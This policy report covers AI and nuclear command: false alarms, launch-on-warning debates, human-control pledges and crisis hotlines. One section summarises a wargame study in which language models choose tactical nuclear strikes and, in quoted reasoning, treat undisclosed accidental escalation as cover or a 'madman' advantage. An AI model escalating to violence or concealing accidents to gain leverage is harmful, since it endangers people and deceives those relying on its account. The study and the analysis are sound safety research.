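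Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected its output and shot the aircraft down. The Patriot crew that destroyed a British Tornado over Kuwait in 2003 made the opposite mistake, trusting a system that was wrong. Telling crews to trust the machine less would have helped only in the Tornado case.

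### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models make the decisions instead of people. GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. One had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a larger army and a leader willing to take risks.

Each turn, both models assess the crisis, forecast the opponent's move, announce an intention and choose an action. The action need not match the announcement, and neither side sees the other's choice until both have committed. The 30 options are described in words, and Payne gave each one a number that he hid from the models. Returning all forces to their starting positions is 0, all-out conventional war is 100, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target is 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's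 capital and cities is 1,000.

Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory won.

| Model | Games in which it reached 450 or more | 850 or more (threat to destroy cities) | 1,000 (strategic nuclear war) |
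|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Payne describes this as near-universal tactical nuclear use, but two of the options above 450 are threats rather than strikes, so the share of games with nuclear explosions may be somewhat lower.

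No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but the models did choose to return their forces to the starting positions 45 times. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) therefore overstate the result in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* when they write that the models "never chose peace".

### Accidents built into the game

Payne's game also included accidental escalation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just a nuclear signal, the game had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that the escalation was an accident, much as only India knew at first why a BrahMos was flying into Pakistan.

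Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, which is about what one would expect. If each side makes ten nuclear-level moves, each with a 10% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real forces have a far lower accident rate, so the game is useful for studying responses to accidents, not for estimating how often they happen.

GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated the action it had chosen. In one game, it had chosen a final nuclear warning. In the other, it had chosen an expanded campaign of tactical strikes, which it had described in its reasoning as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident turned them into an attack on cities. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and only once.

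A model could tell its opponent about an accident in a public statement, but in some of the reasoning Payne quotes, the models treated silence as an advantage. GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident had opened a "madman" window, because the opponent might now believe it would escalate unpredictably. Claude suggested that an undisclosed accident could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. These are selected examples, so they do not measure how often the models stayed silent, but they show why a country in a missile's path might doubt even an immediate explanation.

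### What the rules rewarded

The scoring helps explain the absence of concessions, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but deaths did not affect who won. A model that made a concession while its opponent attacked would lose territory every time, and it could see the territorial balance before its next move.

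The prompts also encouraged nuclear use. In one scenario, the prompt included the line "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and a statement that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, it contained a warning of the regime's destruction and a statement that all options must be considered. A human player given the same instructions and scoring system might also use nuclear weapons, but Payne's games had no human players for comparison. Payne cites two simulations from 2024 as forerunners. In one, several models tended to escalate, and in the other, models were more aggressive than human national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

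The models played strategists and did not interpret sensor data. In the scenario closest to a missile warning, intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the opponent was preparing to strike first, but the background briefing for one side described its intelligence as moderate with significant gaps. Playing that side, Claude cited the gaps, warned that acting on flawed intelligence could cause the war it was trying to prevent, and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. In another game of the same scenario, Gemini launched a strategic nuclear attack on the fourth turn. The game never established whether the warning was true, so it could not show which model was better at recognising a false alarm.

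With only 21 games, a few unusual ones can also shift the percentages a lot. Payne expected newer versions to replace all three models soon and thought the new versions might behave differently.

### The machine as adviser

No state has publicly given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes doing so. His games are still relevant because a model without that authority could influence a launch by advising someone who has little time to decide.

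Militaries already use AI to save time. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps identify targets, during the 2026 war against Iran. It gave senior commanders, in minutes, information that used to take hours or days to get. Maven does not advise on nuclear launches, but a leader with 15 minutes to decide whether to launch would find such a system even more appealing.

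In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita share Higgins's concern that automation bias can weaken human control. Nazir and Imtiaz, like Podvig, worry about warnings that nobody can explain. Petrov knew his satellites could fail, but an official given an unexplained 94% launch probability would have much less basis for judging whether the warning was false.

The aircraft experiments give some idea of the danger. When the AI was wrong, young members of the public followed it into error about 18% of the time, even though the correct answer was in front of them. A president could not check a claim about an enemy's intentions in the same way. The president's situation is closer to the harder rounds, which Kahn and colleagues left out because the picture hid a feature that participants needed.

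The cadets' results suggest that training could reduce the problem, at least for officers who assess warnings. But Kahn and colleagues point out that a military could still make mistakes by ordering its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Training individuals to be sceptical would not help much if their checklist required them to follow the algorithm.

### Did less time make firing more likely?

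For language models, the answer depends heavily on the model. The table compares Payne's open-ended games with those that had a deadline.

| Model | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline | Wins against other models, open-ended | Wins against other models, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0% | 75% |

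Claude and Gemini were each about as aggressive with a deadline as without one, but GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it seem exceptionally cautious. Payne suggests that its training had given it a strong preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, though he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI.

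The games with deadlines also had different stories, some about national survival, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But GPT-5.2 also crossed the threshold in both of its games about mining rights, where losing meant economic and technological decline rather than destruction. On the last turn of one of these games, when it was behind, it wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat".

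Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns but not the time to think on each one. GPT-5.2 escalated because there would be no later chance to recover. A president who expects to lose the land-based missiles in 15 minutes also has to decide quickly, and the games do not test that pressure.

The evidence on people is weaker. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which had tighter time limits and pictures that hid more of the aircraft, participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after advice from AI and 4.1 points more often after advice from a human. People under pressure therefore relied slightly more on advice, whether it came from AI or a human. But the harder rounds always came last, so fatigue or practice may also have contributed. The experiment also did not involve firing weapons.

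The volunteers in The Nuclear Biscuit chose whether to launch, but descriptions of the simulation mention only one countdown length, 15 minutes, so their readiness to retaliate may have had little to do with the time limit. In a 2017 survey experiment described by Scientific American, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to judge a written scenario, with no incoming missiles, in which a nuclear strike on Iran would save 20,000 American troops. About 56% approved of the strike if it would kill 100,000 Iranians, and about 48% approved if it would kill two million.

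A direct test would give different groups the same uncertain warning and options, and vary only the time allowed. If people with 30 minutes retaliated as often as people with five, extra time alone would not be much of a safeguard.

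## Making more time instead of deciding faster

Critics of automation mostly assume that a leader with more time would make fewer mistakes. They want to remove the need for a fast decision, which for the United States means giving up launch on warning. Other proposals would keep weapons less ready to fire or require rivals to explain an accidental launch immediately. Most nuclear states have instead promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, but a hurried leader can still make a terrible mistake under that policy.

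### The dispute over launching on warning

The United States calls its option to launch on warning "launch under attack". *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) traces the option to a fear in the 1970s that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy American silos. The Pentagon wanted to shuttle 200 new MX missiles among 5,000 shelters so that the Soviets could not find them, but Nevada and Utah refused to host them. The Pentagon instead put 50 in existing silos and relied on launch under attack as an "interim" measure, which is still in force. A Soviet official's archive later showed that Soviet missiles had not reached the feared accuracy even by 1991.

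Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, thinks the option puts dangerous pressure on a president. He quotes General George Lee Butler, the first head of Strategic Command, who said in 1998 that the command had to be able to destroy 80% of an adversary's nuclear forces. It could not promise this if the president waited for an attack to land, so it built a process that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before the attack landed.

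Matthew Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, defends the option in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs* (2024). He argues that it makes an attack less attractive, because the attacker has to consider that its warheads may land on empty silos. He also lists safeguards: every launch control centre can send an "inhibit launch" order to a silo, crews use manual locks and safing pins, and the Air Force has teams look for ways to launch a missile without authority.

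Von Hippel wrote that there was "not a single system" to deal with a mistaken or unauthorized launch, and Costlow is right that this was too sweeping. But the safeguards Costlow cites mostly concern unauthorized launches. In *The Author Responds*, von Hippel (2024) said his subject was an authorized but mistaken launch, which a president orders within ten minutes because Strategic Command believes a false warning. A crew can send an inhibit order if another crew tries to launch on its own, but it has no reason to send one after a valid order from the president.

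*Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, by Brown and Lewis, cites an estimate that the president would have at most 12 minutes to decide, and von Hippel puts it at less than 10. Both figures are well below the 20 minutes left after detection and checking in the table at the start of this report, because officers also have to reach the president and explain the options, and the missiles need a few minutes to launch.

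Superiors may also punish warning crews for taking longer. Bruce Blair, whom von Hippel quotes, wrote that in the two scariest false alarms the crews took eight minutes to cancel the alert instead of the three allowed by protocol, and that their superiors fired them on the spot. If one of these was the November 1979 alarm, Blair's figure conflicts with Harold Brown's account, in which officers dismissed the attack in under six minutes. A crew that had heard the story would still have a good reason to report before checking.

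On deterrence, von Hippel replies that the United States keeps about 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea, and that an enemy undeterred by those would not be deterred by missiles in silos either. This seems right as long as submarines remain hard to find. The American government's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* said that the United States could launch under attack but did not rely on doing so for a credible response.

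Costlow could answer that an option deters even if no president intends to use it, because an enemy can't be sure of that. This is his best argument, and it would allow a president to keep the capability while privately resolving to wait. Butler's account is the main reason to doubt that this arrangement is stable. If the option exists, officers will plan around it and present it, and a president hearing the briefing for the first time may not know that waiting is possible. Von Hippel would therefore retire the silo missiles. In a crisis, bombers could take off on warning instead, since crews can turn them back.

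### Deciding after the attack is confirmed

Retired Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD, proposed a less drastic change called "decide under attack". *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) explains how it would work. On receiving a warning, the president could order a strike to take place later. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If an attack killed the president or cut communications, the forces would carry out the strike.

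With a delayed launch order, the president would no longer have to choose between launching on doubtful evidence and perhaps losing the ability to launch. No warheads arrived in the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, so a leader who had given such an order would have had plenty of time to cancel it.

The drawback is that many silo missiles would be destroyed before they could launch. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds would survive a Russian attack, compared with about a hundred in the simulations described earlier. Even a hundred, together with the submarines, would leave the United States with a large force. The United States would also have fewer targets worth hitting in Russia, since many Russian silos would be empty.

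Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might exploit a delayed order by faking a warning on several systems at once, waiting for the president to give the order and then cutting the communications needed to cancel it. They answer that backup channels would still work because no real attack had damaged them. This is more reassuring in peacetime than in a conventional war, when an enemy may be bombing or jamming those channels anyway. The order would be much safer if it told commanders to act only after they had detected nuclear explosions. It would then closely resemble Perimeter, except that the crews would be following the orders of a president who had already considered the warning.

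India and Pakistan have more to gain from waiting, because no equipment can lengthen the six-minute flight between their capitals. But their leaders would have to trust that enough weapons, and someone authorized to use them, would survive the first hit. After the strike on Nur Khan, Pakistan's leaders may find that hard to believe.

### Lower alert and the race to raise it

A government can also make its weapons physically unable to launch quickly, which specialists call de-alerting. Brown and Lewis list many ways to do this, including pinning open a safety switch in each silo, piling several metres of soil on the silo lid, leaving an electronic part off a submarine's missile tubes, and removing the guidance units. The most thorough method is to store the warheads away from the missiles.

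George W. Bush and Barack Obama both called for taking missiles off "hair-trigger" alert while running for president, but both kept them on alert once in office. Obama's 2010 review gave the standard objection that, in a crisis, each side would want to make its missiles ready again, and the side that finished first might attack before the other caught up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country needs 6 hours to put its warheads back on its missiles and its rival needs 24. For 18 hours, the first country could attack the rival's land-based missiles before they could be used to retaliate. Knowing this, the rival would start early, perhaps because of a rumour, and its trucks would look like preparations for war in satellite pictures. The Defense Science Board called the idea "unwise in the extreme".

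This objection is strong for a country that keeps most of its weapons in silos. It is much weaker if submarines at sea can retaliate throughout the 18 hours, because finishing first would then gain the attacker little. Both countries could also choose methods that take about the same time to reverse, and let inspectors check them.

Brown and Lewis would rather change the military's orders than its hardware. The president would tell the military to plan and train on the assumption that retaliation could come days after an attack. Some missiles would stay on alert, but only so that the president could delay retaliation. Because the warheads would stay on the missiles, there would be no race to put them back. But Moscow and Beijing could not see the change in orders, so they would have little reason to relax. The next president could also quickly reverse the orders.

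The 2010 review endorsed an easier measure, which is to keep missiles aimed at the open ocean in peacetime. This protects only against an accidental launch, because a president who believed a false alarm would have the missiles retargeted before launch.

### Pledges of human control

Promising to keep a person in charge is easier than changing how forces operate, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement to that effect. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists none from Israel or North Korea. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, which makes a pledge about them difficult. North Korea passed a law in 2022 that instead provides for automatic strikes.

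| State | What it has said | Does this cover the warning as well as the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 review, reaffirmed in May 2026: a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions | yes |
| Britain and France | 2022 joint paper with the United States: human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions | yes |
| China | 2024 statement with the United States: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | no |
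| Russia | 2026 report: human judgment plays a "decisive role" | unclear |
| India | 2026 statement: decisions will remain under human control | no |
| Pakistan | supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons; also endorsed a broader 2024 text agreed in South Korea | yes, through the 2024 text |
| Israel, North Korea | no pledge listed | – |

The US Congress has passed a narrower version. Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions. The section covers carrying out an order but not the warning that leads a president to give it, and it states a policy without imposing a ban or penalties.

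Policy can change quickly too. The first draft of a 2023 American declaration on military AI included human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version dropped it (Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). On 5 June 2026, Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable and within the chain of command (Washington Examiner, *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet*, 2026). These two aims are compatible in principle, but whether they stay compatible depends on how much the Pentagon is willing to slow down for checks.

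### Who voted against human control

In 2025 Mexico proposed the first United Nations resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. It demanded that humans keep control and oversight of those systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States were among those opposed. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* gives the vote as 118 to 9, also with 44 abstentions, which matches the full Assembly's vote on 1 December.

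No nuclear weapon state voted in favour, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. (The term often means only the five recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty.) France and the United States therefore voted against a principle both had publicly endorsed.

The United States said it opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the Assembly passed by 167 to 5, because the text could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, sees the US vote on the nuclear resolution as part of the same outlook, which is plausible but his inference. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the American delegate did not explain that vote and referred colleagues to a joint statement with Britain and France on several nuclear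 resolutions.

The wording may have contributed. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) begins by reaffirming that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only guarantee against their use. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence might well object to that statement, whatever it thought of AI.

States without nuclear weapons had more specific complaints. Japan abstained because it wanted the text to better balance the risks and opportunities of AI. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text failed to address what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular, and that it could have covered how AI might reduce the risk of war in more depth. Egypt also voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to win over nuclear states, which "elected to turn their back" anyway.

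A year later, at a UN conference, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. None of the nine attended, according to WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### Ninety seconds to approve

Suppose that software classifies a group of tracks as a nuclear attack, an officer confirms the classification with one click, and the president approves retaliation ninety seconds later. The software's judgment would have determined the outcome unless somebody had a reason to reject it. This process would still satisfy the Chinese and Indian statements, because the president made the decision, and it would satisfy Congress, because people took positive action to carry out the order. It may even satisfy the American promise of 2022, since a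 human was in the loop when the warning went to the president.

Ninety seconds can be enough to assess a warning. In November 1979, American officers needed only sixty because they could compare the display with direct sensor data. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant in 2028 who has just under two minutes to assess a warning. His new machine-learning tools have made the raw sensor data inaccessible, so more time looking at the screen would not leave him any better informed.

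A useful pledge would therefore specify what the person must be able to check. It could require an officer to compare unprocessed data from two kinds of sensor before anyone recommends a launch, and protect officers who report that they are unsure. This would catch many false alarms, but it would not reveal what warhead a real missile carries or the intent behind its launch.

New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues for more help from machines. A president with only a few minutes can't weigh the military and civilian consequences of several possible strikes, so a decision-support tool might lead to a more careful choice than today's briefing does. Kimball worries about such a tool because a frightened leader may choose from the options it lists without asking what is missing. Both may be right. But the paper concedes that a president with hours or days and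 a large staff of human advisers might still decide better, which is a good reason to give presidents more time.

### From a principle to working safeguards

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but clearly insufficient. In July 2026 he proposed that nuclear states physically disconnect the AI used in early warning from the systems that can launch weapons. He also proposed that they stop using AI to choose nuclear targets, give up plans for prompt retaliation, and report regularly to an international group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command.

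In November, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argued that agreements between rivals must turn the broad political principle into operational safeguards. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are not currently discussing how to do this, so there is little to build on.

Disconnecting the software is the most practical of Kimball's proposals. It would stop a faulty classifier from launching anything by itself, and a country that did it would be safer even if its rivals cheated. It would not stop a person from approving a launch in ninety seconds based on a faulty classification. Ending prompt retaliation would address that case directly, but militaries have resisted that proposal for decades.

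Foreign governments could hardly verify any of this. An inspector can count silos but cannot easily confirm what software a rival's warning centre runs or whether an officer looks at the raw data. Regular reports to experts would at least give governments something to ask questions about.

### Hotlines and launch notices

The country that launched the missile can explain what it intended, information that no sensor can provide. The sooner the explanation arrives, the more time it adds for deciding how to respond.

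| Channel or notice | What it could have added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket | the whole flight, since the radar crew would have known in advance | Norway sent it, but it probably never reached the crew |
| American-Russian centre for sharing launch data | perhaps several minutes, by letting each side compare the other's data | agreed in principle in 1998, never built |
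| India-Pakistan military hotline, March 2022 | up to about six minutes before impact | India did not use it |
| The same hotline, May 2025 | nothing for a missile in flight | the call took place six and a half hours after the first request |
| Taiwan's messages to Beijing, July 2016 | almost nothing during a two-minute flight | Taipei sent them, but Beijing did not respond directly |

The planned American-Russian centre would have been especially useful against false alarms. Officers from both countries would have sat together with launch data from both warning systems. In a false alarm like the one in 1983, the Americans could have shown their Russian colleagues that no missile had left the United States. An attacker would find satellite data harder to fake than a denial over the telephone. Brown and Lewis report that the project languished under Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, and that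 Obama's attempt to revive it had little success.

India and Pakistan had a suitable channel in 2022. The Stimson Center (2024), an American think tank, notes that the heads of military operations had agreed only a year earlier to use their hotline to "resolve any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding". A stray missile is a clear example of such a situation.

A prompt call to Pakistan could have been useful. After Taiwan accidentally launched a missile in 2016, officers there began telephoning their superiors within about a minute. Suppose the Indian crew had done the same, and a duty officer with standing permission had reached Pakistan two minutes later. If the launch was at Ambala, the call would have arrived at about the time Pakistan first detected the missile, more than six minutes before it crashed. If the launch was near Sirsa, Pakistan would have had just under four minutes' notice.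 If the officer had needed ten minutes to get permission from New Delhi, the call would have come around the time of the crash or later.

After the accident, many analysts wanted India and Pakistan to extend their agreement on notice of ballistic missile tests to cruise missiles. The Stimson Center explains why they did not. The accident never became a crisis, so neither government felt much need to act. India preferred to correct its own procedures because a new agreement would have looked like a concession to Pakistan's criticism. India also says that its cruise missiles are not nuclear, and putting them under the same rules as ballistic missiles would blur that distinction.

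Requiring each country to report any unplanned launch at once would avoid the last problem. The requirement could cover every missile that might cross the border, whatever its warhead, so India would concede nothing about the BrahMos. The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union has a similar requirement, but only for nuclear weapons. An Indian-Pakistani version would need to name the duty officers and let them call without asking a minister first.

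The politics are discouraging. In November 2026, India and Israel cast the only two votes against a resolution by Pakistan and Belarus on regional arms control, which 180 countries supported, according to ETV Bharat's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026). India said that its security concerns extend beyond the region, presumably meaning China. It has opposed such texts before, so the vote does not show that its position has hardened. India and Pakistan have also reached agreements after frightening episodes, including a promise to give advance notice of exercises near the border, which followed crises over large exercises in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

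China and Taiwan don't even have a hotline that both sides reliably answer, and neither do the two Koreas. Beijing suspended its regular contacts with Taipei's government in June 2016, days before the Taiwanese missile killed a fisherman. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine calls in April 2023. The American-led UN Command has had its own telephone line to North Korean officers at Panmunjom, but Seoul would have to rely on the Command to pass on a message.

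Even a perfect hotline would be of little use during a three-minute flight across the Taiwan Strait or from Pyongyang to Seoul. The missile would land before the crew had understood its mistake and somebody had found an interpreter. A call would matter in the following hour, while the other government was deciding what to do, but it could not help if that government had already ordered its forces, or programmed its machines, to respond immediately.
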